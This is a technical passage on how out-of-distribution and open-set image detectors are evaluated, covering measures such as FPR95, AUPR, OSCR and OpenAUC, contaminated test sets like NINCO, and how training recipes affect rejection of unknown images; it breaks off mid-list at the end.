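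The name FPR95 has two meanings. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) fixes the share of known images accepted at 95%, as above. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) points out that other studies set the threshold to reject 95% of the unknown images and report the share of known images wrongly rejected. In this example, rejecting all three unknown images requires a threshold above 0.85, which also rejects two of the four known images, so the same detector has an "FPR95" of 50%. AUROC is the same whichever group the evaluator treats as positive.

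### When unknown images are rare

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common unknown images are. This makes them easy to compare between test sets, but they don't show how often a rejection will be right in use. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are unknown, and accepts 95% of the known images and 40% of the unknown ones. It rejects 495 known images and 60 unknown ones, so only 11% of its rejections are right.

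The share of rejections that are right is the *precision*. If unknown images make up a share $\pi$ of the input, and the system rejects a share $r_u$ of the unknown images and $r_k$ of the known ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\, r_u}{\pi\, r_u + (1-\pi)\, r_k}$$

With the same rejection rates, precision would be 92% if half the images were unknown and 57% if a tenth were. When only 1% are unknown, a system that catches 60 unknown images can reach 50% precision only if it wrongly rejects no more than 60 of the 9,900 known ones. That means accepting 99.4% of known images, a much stricter requirement than the 95% in FPR95. A detector with 11% precision may still be useful, because it reduces the share of unknown images among those accepted from 1% to 0.4%. Whether that justifies wrongly rejecting 495 known images depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

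The ranking of detectors can reverse when the images they are meant to detect are rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a comparison of detectors for AI-generated images, considers a stream in which 1% of images are synthetic. An ensemble of detectors would have a precision of 13% on that stream, compared with 57% for one of the single detectors, because the ensemble raised false alarms 9.4 times as often. The paper advises operators to set the threshold using their own base rate of synthetic images.

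The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does depend on rarity. *Recall* is the share of unknown images rejected, and the curve plots precision against it. A common way to calculate the area is average precision. The evaluator rejects images one score at a time, starting with the lowest, and records the precision $P_j$ and recall $R_j$ after each step:

$$\text{AUPR} = \sum_j (R_j - R_{j-1})\,P_j$$

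In the set of seven, the first two images rejected are both unknown, so precision is 1 at each. The third unknown image, which scores 0.85, is the fifth rejected, so precision falls to 3/5. Each unknown image accounts for a third of the recall, so AUPR is (1 + 1 + 3/5)/3, or 87%. An evaluator can also treat known images as the ones to find and work down from the highest score, which gives an AUPR of 89%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, reports both versions and combines them using a harmonic mean.

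If the set contained ten copies of each known image, AUROC would stay at 83%, but AUPR would rise to 99% for known images and fall to 71% for unknown ones. It would fall because rejecting the unknown image that scored 0.85 would also mean rejecting 20 known images. An AUPR from a test set with equal numbers of known and unknown images is therefore a poor guide to how a system will perform when one image in a hundred is unknown. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* reports AUPR separately for each share of unknown images.

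The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) also averages over thresholds and ignores which known class the classifier chose. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) illustrate the effect of averaging with results from an online-advertising contest. The algorithm with the largest area was not the best at almost every level of recall. Two others had equal areas, but one of them could not reach a precision above 0.5.

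### OSCR and OpenAUC

Dhamija and colleagues proposed the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve to measure rejection and naming together. They adapted it from a curve used in face recognition, where a system must both notice that a person is on its list and identify them. For each threshold $\theta$, the vertical axis shows the *correct classification rate* (CCR), which counts only known images that are both accepted and correctly named. The horizontal axis shows the false positive rate (FPR), the share of unknown images accepted:

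$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known images with } \gamma \ge \theta \text{ and the correct label}}{\text{all known images}} \qquad \text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown images with } \gamma \ge \theta}{\text{all unknown images}}$$

As the threshold falls through the seven scores, the curve takes these values:

| Threshold | CCR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 2/4 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 2/4 | 1/3 |
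| 0.80 | 2/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.60 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.50 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.40 | 3/4 | 1 |

The curve has a height of 2/4 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 3/4 over the other two thirds. The area under it is (2/4 + 3/4 + 3/4)/3 = 8/12, or 67%.

*OpenAUC* (2022) gives a simpler way to compute this area, which works with any detection score. OpenAUC is the probability that the classifier names a random known image correctly and also scores it above a random unknown image:

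$$\text{OpenAUC} = P(\text{correct label and } \gamma_k > \gamma_u)$$

The known images at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 are classified correctly and win 3, 3 and 2 comparisons, respectively. The misclassified image at 0.80 adds nothing, so the total is again 8/12.

The area cannot exceed closed-set accuracy, which is 75% here. CCR counts only correctly named images, so the curve peaks at 75%, when the system accepts everything, and the horizontal axis is only 1 unit long. Even a perfect ranking of known above unknown images would give an area of 75%. The actual area is 1/12 lower because one pair is in the wrong order, with the correctly named image at 0.60 scoring below the unknown image at 0.85.

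A larger area therefore does not always mean better rejection. Correcting the label of the image at 0.80 would raise the area from 8/12 to 10/12 without changing any score. Van den Bergh and colleagues found in their experiments that the area closely followed closed-set accuracy, and that some training methods with a high AUROC had a small area because they had become worse at naming known classes. They recommend reading the area alongside accuracy and AUROC.

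Accuracy and AUROC cannot replace the area. Suppose the correctly named image at 0.90 and the misclassified one at 0.80 swapped scores. Accuracy would stay at 3/4 and AUROC at 10/12, but the area would fall to 7/12, because an unknown image would outrank a second correctly named one. *OpenAUC* proves that any formula combining only accuracy and AUROC has this weakness. The paper also criticises two older measures. The open-set F-score combines precision and recall over the known classes only, and a system can often match another's score while accepting every unknown image. Normalised accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on known and unknown images. In two of the paper's experiments, its best value came at a threshold that rejected very few unknown images.

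The area under OSCR still averages over false positive rates that an operator might never tolerate. *OpenAUC* acknowledges that its own measure has this problem, gives self-driving as an example, and suggests using only the part of the curve with low false positive rates. An experiment by Dhamija and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They trained one network on handwritten digits in the ordinary way and another with their Objectosphere loss, which pushes the features of outside images towards zero. They then tested both with Devanagari characters as the unknown images. When the networks accepted 10% of these, their CCRs were 90% and 98%. When they accepted only 1%, the CCRs were 8% and 97%.

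Reporting CCR at a stated FPR avoids this averaging. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on open-set recognition with closely related classes, reports CCR at 5% FPR together with the area. In the set of seven, a 5% limit lets no unknown image through, and CCR is 2/4. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) points out that CCR can still hide a failure in a small class. If a test has 900 horses and 100 goats, a system that accepts and correctly names every horse but rejects every goat has a CCR of 90%.

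### Separating correct from incorrect labels

Rejecting a known image is usually a mistake, but if the classifier has labelled it wrongly, the rejection prevents a wrong answer. If the score of the misclassified image falls from 0.80 to 0.10, AUROC drops from 10/12 to 8/12, as though the detector had become worse. The area under OSCR stays at 8/12, since a misclassified image contributes nothing at any score. *Improved Robustness to Open Set Inputs via Tempered Mixup* (2020) describes the area as rewarding methods that reject misclassified images first, but strictly it just does not penalise these methods.

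*Unified open-set recognition* aims to reject misclassified known images as well as unknown ones. An AUROC for this task compares the three correctly classified images with the other four. It rises from 10/12 to 11/12 when the misclassified image's score changes to 0.10.

Computing the ordinary AUROC separately for correctly and incorrectly named images shows where it comes from. If $a$ is closed-set accuracy, then

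$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

In the set of seven, the correctly named images win 8 of their 9 comparisons and the misclassified one wins 2 of its 3. The average of these two rates, weighted by accuracy, is 3/4 × 8/9 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 10/12. The first term, 8/12, is the area under the OSCR curve.

*The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples* (Cen, Luan and colleagues, 2023) reports separate AUROCs for correctly classified and misclassified known images. The network was trained on CIFAR-100, and the unknown images came from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Using maximum softmax probability, AUROC was 84.7% for correctly classified images and 50.6% for misclassified ones, so the score barely separated misclassified known images from unknown ones. Averaging the two figures, weighted by the shares of known images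 classified correctly (73.3%) and incorrectly (26.7%), gives the paper's overall AUROC of 75.6%.

Separating correctly named images from misclassified ones also changes how large an improvement looks. ODIN, a score that rescales the logits and slightly alters the image, raised overall AUROC by 6 points to 81.7%. Its AUROC was 88.4% for correctly named images and 64.4% for misclassified ones. Multiplying 88.4% by ODIN's accuracy of 72.1% gives an area under OSCR of about 64%, compared with 62% for maximum softmax probability. Most of the 6 points therefore came from ranking misclassified images above unknown ones, which is a disadvantage in a system that should withhold wrong labels, because it makes the system more likely to release them.

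Cen and colleagues also compared the features used to calculate the scores. Misclassified images had features more like those of correctly classified images than those of unknown ones. They conclude that the scores overlap because of how they are calculated, so a different calculation on the same features might separate misclassified images from unknown ones.

### When the threshold stays fixed

Suppose the operator sets a threshold of 0.60, which accepts all four known images and one unknown image. Then a change to the network lowers every score by 0.15. The known images now score 0.80, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.45, and the unknown images score 0.70, 0.35 and 0.25. The same threshold now rejects one of the four known images and still accepts the same unknown image.

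AUROC is still 10/12, because subtracting the same number from two scores does not change which is higher. The areas under the precision-recall and OSCR curves also depend on the order of the scores, so they do not change either. FPR95 stays at 1/3 because the evaluator moves the threshold to 0.45 before calculating the rate. Any other change that keeps the images in the same order also leaves these measures unchanged.

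A measure that depends only on how the scores rank the images has an advantage for comparing methods. Dhamija and colleagues criticise a curve that plots accuracy against a confidence threshold because squaring an algorithm's scores made the algorithm look better, although the ranking of the images was identical. But a system already in use keeps its threshold until someone changes it. To find out whether the system still works, an evaluator has to apply that threshold to the new scores and count the known and unknown images it accepts.

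*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) recommends reporting a fixed-threshold measure beside any summary measure. The evaluator should choose the threshold using known images or a separate set of unknown ones, never the unknown images in the final test, and keep it the same for every test collection. Results for each collection are also worth reporting, since an average can hide opposite changes. The paper proposes a summary measure called AUTC, which averages the areas under two curves. The first curve plots the share of unknown images accepted against the threshold, and the second plots the share of known images rejected. In the example, the drop in scores changes the first area from 0.58 to 0.43 and the second from 0.19 to 0.34. Their average stays at 0.39, so AUTC alone would not reveal the problem. The paper advises reporting the two areas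 separately because one kind of error may be more harmful than the other.

Two further papers distinguish the threshold a system would use in practice from one chosen using the test scores. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) studies systems that must identify radio transmitters even when the receiver changes. It reports how many unknown signals are accepted at a threshold set earlier on data from the original receiver, and how many are accepted at a threshold that retains 90% of known test signals. For image classifiers, *COSTARR* (2025) uses operational open-set accuracy, which measures performance on known and unknown images at a threshold predicted from validation data. This measure is not yet standard, and *SmoothOperator* does not report it.

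### The large-scale evaluation of 2024

The choice of measure affected the conclusions of Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*. They divided ImageNet classes into known, negative and unknown groups. The networks could train on images of the negative classes, as examples of what to reject, but met the unknown classes only in the final test. The evaluation had three parts:

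- In the first, the known classes were breeds of dog, the negatives were other four-legged animals, and the unknowns were distant things such as vehicles and food.
- The second took both known and negative classes from among the dogs and used other four-legged animals as unknowns.
- The third drew all three groups from the same broad categories, so the unknown classes closely resembled the known ones.

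They combined three kinds of training with five detection scores. One network trained only on known images. Another had an extra "garbage" output for the negative images. A third used the Entropic Open-Set loss, which, like Outlier Exposure, trains the network to give every class equal probability on negative images. The scores included maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and OpenMax.

Bisgin and colleagues judged the combinations by CCR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, the last of which is closed-set accuracy. They declined to use the area under OSCR because some curves could not reach low FPRs. If more than 1% of unknown images have a probability that the computer rounds to 1, no threshold can limit acceptance to 1%. They included AUROC only to show that it could mislead. The table gives some of their results for unknown classes in the first and third parts, in percent:

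| Training and score | First: AUROC | First: CCR at 1% FPR | Third: AUROC | Third: CCR at 1% FPR | Third: CCR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known only, maximum softmax | 88.1 | 31.9 | 80.1 | Not reachable | 54.0 |
| Known only, maximum logit | 96.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 21.1 | 51.9 |
| Entropic, maximum softmax | 96.6 | 40.8 | 83.4 | 29.4 | 56.8 |
| Entropic, maximum logit | 97.9 | 49.6 | 83.4 | 25.5 | 55.8 |
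| Entropic, OpenMax | 95.4 | 58.6 | 81.5 | 29.1 | 57.4 |

The maximum logit had the highest AUROC in all three parts, but it often did worse than other methods at the thresholds an operator might choose. In the first part, OpenMax on the entropic network had a lower AUROC than the maximum logit but a CCR 9 points higher at 1% FPR. Closed-set accuracy was almost the same for both, at 69% and 68%, so the two measures rank the methods differently mainly because AUROC averages over thresholds. In the third part, on the network trained only on known images, replacing maximum softmax with the maximum logit raised AUROC by 3.5 points but lowered CCR at 10% FPR by 2 points. Of the two, only the maximum logit could operate at 1% FPR.

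How much training on negatives helped depended heavily on which classes appeared in the test. In the third part, with maximum softmax, the entropic loss raised CCR at 10% FPR from 43% to 66% when the images to reject came from the negative classes. When they came from classes the network had never seen, CCR rose only from 54% to 57%. Bisgin and colleagues concluded that no method clearly improved on maximum softmax when known and unknown classes were similar. They don't report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

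They also found the garbage output inferior to the entropic loss throughout, although they had reduced the weight of negative images only when training the garbage output. In a newer study, Van den Bergh and colleagues, including all four researchers behind the 2024 evaluation, returned to the same three divisions of ImageNet, this time reporting the area under OSCR. The garbage output came out ahead, and it did best with scores that take the length of the feature vector into account. They did not retest the entropic loss, but they did test two close relatives, Outlier Exposure and the Objectosphere loss. Both did well on small datasets, but in the third division they did worse than ordinary training with most scores. The 2024 preference for the entropic loss is therefore doubtful as a general rule.

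The damage fell mostly on known classes that resembled the negatives. Van den Bergh and colleagues reproduced the damage with handwritten digits, using negative characters that looked like a 1 or a 9. With Outlier Exposure and the Objectosphere loss, CCR for the digit 1 ranged from 58% to 89% depending on the combination of training and score, while digits other than 1 and 9 stayed above 96%. An average over all ten digits would largely hide the damage, so CCR for each class is worth reporting too.

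## Choosing test images, and whether accuracy predicts rejection

A detector's AUROC depends heavily on which unknown images the evaluator picks, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what those images showed. Krumpl and colleagues broke down the variation in AUROC across 56 networks, 21 detectors and four kinds of unknown image. The kind of image accounted for 34% of the variation, the network alone for 10% and the detector alone for 7%.

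### Held-out classes and borrowed collections

The simplest test holds out some classes of a dataset during training. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard small versions. Researchers train on six CIFAR-10 classes and hold out four, the same split as for the MNIST digits described earlier. With TinyImageNet, they train on 20 classes and hold out 180. They repeat each test with five different splits of the classes and average the results.

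Known and unknown images then come from the same source, so a detector cannot separate them by picture quality or style. A common variant loses this advantage because it trains on four vehicle-like classes from CIFAR-10 and takes its unknowns, such as bees and porcupines, from CIFAR-100. Vaze and colleagues argue that it is impossible to tell whether a network in this test responds to a new kind of object or to low-level differences between the pictures.

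Their own Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) controls how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones. For birds, it uses labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and counts an unknown species as hard if it shares many attributes with a known one. For ImageNet, it uses the tree of concepts from which the dataset took its classes. The usual thousand classes are the known ones, and the candidates for unknown classes come from the much larger full database. Vaze and colleagues add up each candidate's distances in the tree to all thousand known classes. The thousand candidates with the smallest totals form SSB-Hard, and the thousand with the largest form SSB-Easy. Because the total covers all known classes, an "easy" class can still be very close to one of them.

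How closely unknown classes resemble the known ones affects AUROC much more than how many there are. With a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 78.7% on SSB-Easy and 72.8% on SSB-Hard. Raising the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, although it raises openness, as defined by Scheirer and colleagues, from 18% to 59%.

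Most large-scale tests skip the retraining and use an already trained ImageNet network, with unknown images taken from other collections. Researchers usually treat SSB-Hard and NINCO as near OOD, and iNaturalist (photographs of plants), Textures (photographs of surface patterns) and OpenImage-O (varied photographs) as far OOD. This division is only a rough guide, since a photograph of zebra stripes counts as a texture, and therefore as far OOD, even though zebra is an ImageNet class.

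### Unknown images that show known classes

The zebra is a real example. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet and counted those that showed an object from one of the thousand known classes, excluding unclear cases.

| Test set | Share showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-Easy | 53.4% |
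| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination is visible in the labels. The Places class "hayfield" overlaps with ImageNet's "hay", and most of the fungi in Species belong to ImageNet's "mushroom" class. Bitterwolf and colleagues call these cases categorical. In incidental cases, the label matches no ImageNet class but the picture also contains an object from one, such as a plate beside a table knife.

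A detector that accepts a hayfield is right, but the evaluation counts an error. Let $c$ be the share of contaminated images, $a$ the share of those that the detector accepts, and $f$ the share of truly unknown images that it accepts. The measured rate is

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{measured}} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose 40% of the images in a test set of unknowns are contaminated, meaning that they contain known objects. A weak network accepts 50% of the contaminated images and 30% of the truly unknown ones, so its measured false-positive rate is 0.20 + 0.18 = 38%. A stronger network accepts 90% and 20%, so its measured rate is 0.36 + 0.12 = 48%. The stronger network looks worse because it recognises more of the known objects. On Species, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of images with known objects would still have an FPR95 of about 54%.

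Bitterwolf and colleagues show this happening with a photograph of a flying fox, an unknown animal, in front of some oranges, a known class. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, confidently recognised the oranges, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 called the animal a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that this counted as a correct rejection. Removing the contaminated images from Species lowered a vision transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 points with maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance, so contamination had hidden part of the Mahalanobis distance's lead.

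An error rate can also be suspiciously low. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the nearest-neighbour score accepted only 11% of a collection of textures. If a quarter of those images showed a known object, as in the audit, the score must have rejected more than half of the images with known objects. Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 15,000 photographs used as unknowns, taken from 360 ImageNet classes dropped after 2010. In the audit, Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 26.9% of their sample from those classes, which suggests that about 4,000 of the 15,000 photographs showed known objects. OpenMax's advantage over softmax was 3,450 images. Part of that came from fooling images, so OpenMax may well still be better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

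Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid the problem. They chose 64 classes and checked each one's definition against every keyword of the ImageNet classes. For example, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because the ImageNet class "orangutan" could include it, even though one of that class's keywords names only the Bornean species. They then inspected every image themselves, with a network's five best guesses shown as a reminder of what to look for, and discarded doubtful ones. This left 5,879 images. *ImageNet-OOD*, another manually curated set, has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

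Because NINCO is divided into classes, it can reveal failures that an average hides. The combination with the lowest mean error, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, wrongly accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often mistake for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which resemble bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues also added 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black frames like those a failed camera might produce. With another type of network, ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black image, while a score based on the angle between feature vectors accepted none.

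Some of the test images treated as known are mislabelled too. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,597 images from ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the thousand classes. Of these, 962 did show a known class, 980 were too ambiguous to settle, and 655 showed something identifiable outside the known classes, such as a tropical fish originally labelled as an electric ray. These 655 are only 1.3% of the validation images, but FPR95 is measured with just 5% of the validation images rejected, so they would make up a quarter of the images a perfect detector rejected.

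Rozumnyi and colleagues turned the 655 images into a test set. The images were collected in the same way as the known ones, so a detector cannot exploit a difference in photographic style, as it might with NINCO. Across eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, each with its best detector, FPR95 ranged from 64.4% to 80.2%. For the network they compared across test sets, FPR95 was 3.8 times that on NINCO. These images had fooled human labellers, so they are probably harder than the unknown images most systems will meet. They are better for comparing detectors than for predicting an error rate in use.

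### What OpenOOD standardises

Published results are hard to compare if each research group chooses its own test images and settings. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) provides shared code, datasets and evaluation rules, and reports results for nearly 40 methods and their combinations on ImageNet. Besides the standard test, it includes a "full-spectrum" test, which adds images of known classes under covariate shift, such as foxes in fog. A detector that rejects all such images can do well on the standard test but badly on the full-spectrum one.

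The platform also requires each method's adjustable settings to be chosen on separate validation images, some known and some unknown. This makes the comparison even, but assumes that the operator has some unknown images to tune on.

Krumpl and colleagues used OpenOOD for their January 2026 study and ranked the 21 detectors on each network. SCALE, which reshapes the features before computing a score, had the best average rank, 5.2. GRAM, which compares feature statistics from several layers of the network, averaged 6.5. Maximum softmax probability was among the lower-ranked methods. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' September 2026 tests on newer networks, the best detector for six of the eight networks was a version of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales the feature vectors to length 1. In Sun and colleagues' older comparison, the original Mahalanobis distance was by far the worst detector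 on ImageNet.

Even on a shared test set, the ranking of detectors can change with the network. Krumpl and colleagues found that the match between network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Developers usually test a new detector on networks trained in one standard way, so its rank may not hold for a network trained differently.

### Where the link between accuracy and rejection came from

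An evaluator who has no unknown images might hope to judge how well a classifier rejects them from its closed-set accuracy, which can be measured with known images alone. The case for this goes back largely to Vaze and colleagues, who trained a small network on the standard held-out-class tests using three methods, including ordinary training with maximum softmax probability as the score. Accuracy and AUROC rose together, with a Pearson correlation of 0.95, where 1 means that all the points lie on a rising straight line.

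That figure pools results from several datasets. Handwritten digits are easy both to name and to separate from other digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects, so the correlation partly reflects how hard each dataset is. A second experiment avoids this by staying with TinyImageNet and improving the training step by step:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC (maximum logit) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes over the data | 64.3% | 69.6% |
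| 200 passes, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger random changes to the training images | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 passes | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Gradual start and label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

Label smoothing trains the network to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct class. The correlation over the whole series of improvements was 0.93. With better training, this plain method matched or beat the most elaborate open-set methods of the time on most of the standard tests. Some of the progress that earlier papers credited to new detection methods may therefore have come from better training.

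On ImageNet, across several types of network, the correlation between accuracy and rejection performance was 0.88 for SSB-Hard and 0.63 for SSB-Easy. Within the ResNet family, whose members differ mainly in size, it was 0.99 and 1.00. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found that about half of these "unknown" images showed known classes, which would tend to lower the scores of the more accurate networks. The true correlation across types of network may therefore have been stronger than Vaze and colleagues measured.

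They offer two explanations. One is that a more accurate classifier should be better calibrated, meaning that its confidence more closely matches how often it is right, and so should be less confident about unfamiliar images. But calibration on known classes does not determine how confident the classifier will be about images from other classes.

Their other explanation concerns the length of the feature vectors. Lengthening the vector of a correctly classified image lowers the usual loss, so the vectors of known images grow during training. When the network is uncertain about an image, a shorter vector lowers the loss. Vaze and colleagues observed that unknown images behaved like the uncertain ones, and their vectors grew much less. Better training widened this difference in length, which the maximum logit reflects.

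Vaze and colleagues noted that the trend looked less clear at very high accuracies, and that this could mean the relation weakens there.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl and colleagues point out that comparisons between types of network mix several causes. For example, a larger network may be better at both naming and rejecting images because of its size, however it was trained. They therefore used the same network design (ResNet-50) and training images (ImageNet) throughout and varied only the training method. None of the 56 networks was trained specifically for rejection. The eight test sets were SSB-Hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O, two sets of small greyscale images (handwritten digits and clothing), and NINCO's artificial images.

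The original ResNet-50 training gives a baseline accuracy of 76.19%. Among networks up to that baseline, those with higher accuracy tended to reject unknown inputs better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. A rank correlation compares only how the networks are ordered by accuracy and by rejection, and runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical orders. The correlation was −0.082 for networks at or above the baseline and 0.04 for all the networks.

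A value of −0.082 is barely a trend. Krumpl and colleagues describe a rise followed by a fall, but above the baseline, accuracy says almost nothing about rejection. The tiny p-values that accompany the correlations do not change this. They come from pooling many results per network, and such results are not independent. Individual networks show the scatter more clearly:

| Training method | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
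|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 56.2% | 74.5% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| timm A2 | 79.9% | 86.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% |

Adversarial training uses images altered to mislead the network. AugMix combines several distorted versions of one photograph. MixUp blends two photographs and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one photograph into another and mixes the labels in proportion. TorchVision 2 combines MixUp and CutMix with label smoothing and other changes, and timm A2 is another modern recipe. AugMix and MixUp gave the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differed by more than 5 points. TorchVision 2 produced the most accurate of the 56 networks, but that network rejected unknown images no better than an adversarially trained one that misclassifies almost half of known images.

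Contamination cannot be the main cause of the fall, even though accurate networks recognise more of the known objects in SSB-Hard. Krumpl and colleagues found the same pattern on the greyscale digits and the artificial images, and a sharp decline on iNaturalist, where the audit found few known objects.

Earlier studies had reached different conclusions. According to Krumpl and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found a negative correlation between closed-set and open-set performance in large-scale tests. Krumpl and colleagues believe that study missed the rise at lower accuracies because it compared a narrow group of networks trained with outlier images. A study of label noise found a positive relation among networks at or below normal accuracy. These results are compatible if the relation depends on which networks a study includes.

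The effect of accuracy on AUROC also depends on the detector. Across the 56 networks, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 90.7% when the known images were correctly classified and 67.7% when they were misclassified. If both figures stay the same, raising accuracy by 10 points raises overall AUROC by 2.3 points, because fewer known images are misclassified. For GRAM, both figures were 89.7%, so the same gain in accuracy would not change overall AUROC.

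Bitterwolf and colleagues found a similar contrast among networks of many types. With maximum softmax probability, more accurate networks generally made fewer errors on NINCO. When they used the best detector for each network, which almost always used the features directly, the relation disappeared. One network with a modest 82% accuracy then outperformed every network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes alone. It had first trained on the full ImageNet database, which seems to have given it more useful features.

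### Why higher accuracy can come with worse rejection

Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to the effect of some modern training methods on the features. They compared the baseline with MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2. The feature vectors became shorter and less spread out from the baseline to MixUp, then CutMix, then TorchVision 2, and with TorchVision 2 the share of values close to zero rose more than a hundredfold. The largest logits of known images moved into a narrower range, which overlapped more with the range for unknown images.

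The loss function suggests a reason. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises further above the others, so training keeps lengthening the features. If MixUp blends a horse and a cow and sets the target at 60% horse and 40% cow, the loss is lowest when the softmax gives exactly those probabilities. That requires a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ between the two logits, and any larger gap raises the loss. Long features therefore do less to reduce the loss, and they are the signal that Vaze and colleagues found to separate known images from unknown ones.

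With iNaturalist plants as the unknown images, FPR95 changed as follows:

| Training | Accuracy | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

Replacing the baseline network with the CutMix one would raise accuracy by 2.4 points but more than double the number of unknown plants accepted. The performance of ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values, fell even more. It was the better of the two detectors on the baseline but the worse on TorchVision 2, because the pattern of large values it relies on had changed.

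Across all 56 networks, ReAct and SCALE declined most at high accuracy. SCALE still had the best average rank, so a large decline does not make a detector a poor choice on every network. Detectors based on distances or on broader statistics of the features declined less. GRAM's AUROC, for example, averaged only 1.7 points below its value on the baseline network. GEN is an exception to this pattern, because it is computed from the softmax probabilities but also declined very little. KL-Matching did not decline at all, but it was already one of the weaker detectors.

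This account is based on a close study of four networks. Compressed features and worse rejection appeared together, but Krumpl and colleagues did not reverse the compression to see whether rejection recovered. Vaze and colleagues' TinyImageNet results also limit how far the account generalises. A gradual start and label smoothing raised AUROC by almost 5 points in those results, even though label smoothing is also part of TorchVision 2. The effect of label smoothing may depend on its strength, the number of classes and the rest of the training.

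Using a single type of network removed architecture as a variable but limited how widely the results apply. ResNet-50 is an older design, and most of these detectors were developed for networks like it. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers, which were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at rejection. Again, the methods that reshape features declined while those based on distances remained effective. Four networks are too few to show how training and detectors interact in transformers. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a wider range of networks, which makes it less likely that the weak link between accuracy and rejection is specific to ResNet-50.

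### What an unchanged accuracy leaves open

Accuracy measures only whether the correct class has the largest logit on known images. Suppose a network gives two photographs of horses their largest logits for "horse", 10 and 7, and gives a bus, which is not one of its known classes, a largest logit of 4. A change to the network then halves every logit for the horses but leaves those for the bus the same. The order of each horse's logits is unchanged, so both keep their label and accuracy stays the same. But the second horse's largest logit is now 3.5, lower than the bus's, so a detector that rejects images with a low maximum logit has become worse at separating known images from unknown ones.

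If an altered model has the same accuracy as before, it still classifies about as many known images correctly when it rejects nothing. The highest possible area under the OSCR curve is therefore unchanged. The same accuracy also rules out one cause of worse rejection, a larger share of misclassified known images. But overall accuracy does not show whether the same classes or images are still classified correctly, and it contains no information about unknown images.

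A large drop in accuracy is a reason to suspect worse rejection, especially with maximum softmax probability. But the 0.38 correlation comes mainly from adversarially trained networks, and a network that lost accuracy in another way may behave differently. All these studies also compared separately trained networks rather than following one network before and after an edit, so their correlations cannot predict what a particular edit will do.

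Calibration is no better than accuracy as a substitute for testing on unknown images. Krumpl and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.17 between calibration error and AUROC, and it came almost entirely from the adversarially trained networks. Whoever alters a model has to test it again on unknown images, with the detector it will use. If that detector relies on large feature values, as ReAct does, they have particular reason to check whether those values have changed.

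## Why changing the training data changes the scores

Suppose the owners of the animal classifier retire the horse class, retrain the network without the horse pictures, and find that AUROC has fallen. There are four possible causes, and several can act at once:

- The line between known and unknown has moved, so the test itself is different.
- The network no longer has some of the features that helped it tell animals apart.
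- The logits have a different size, or the classes form different clusters in feature space.
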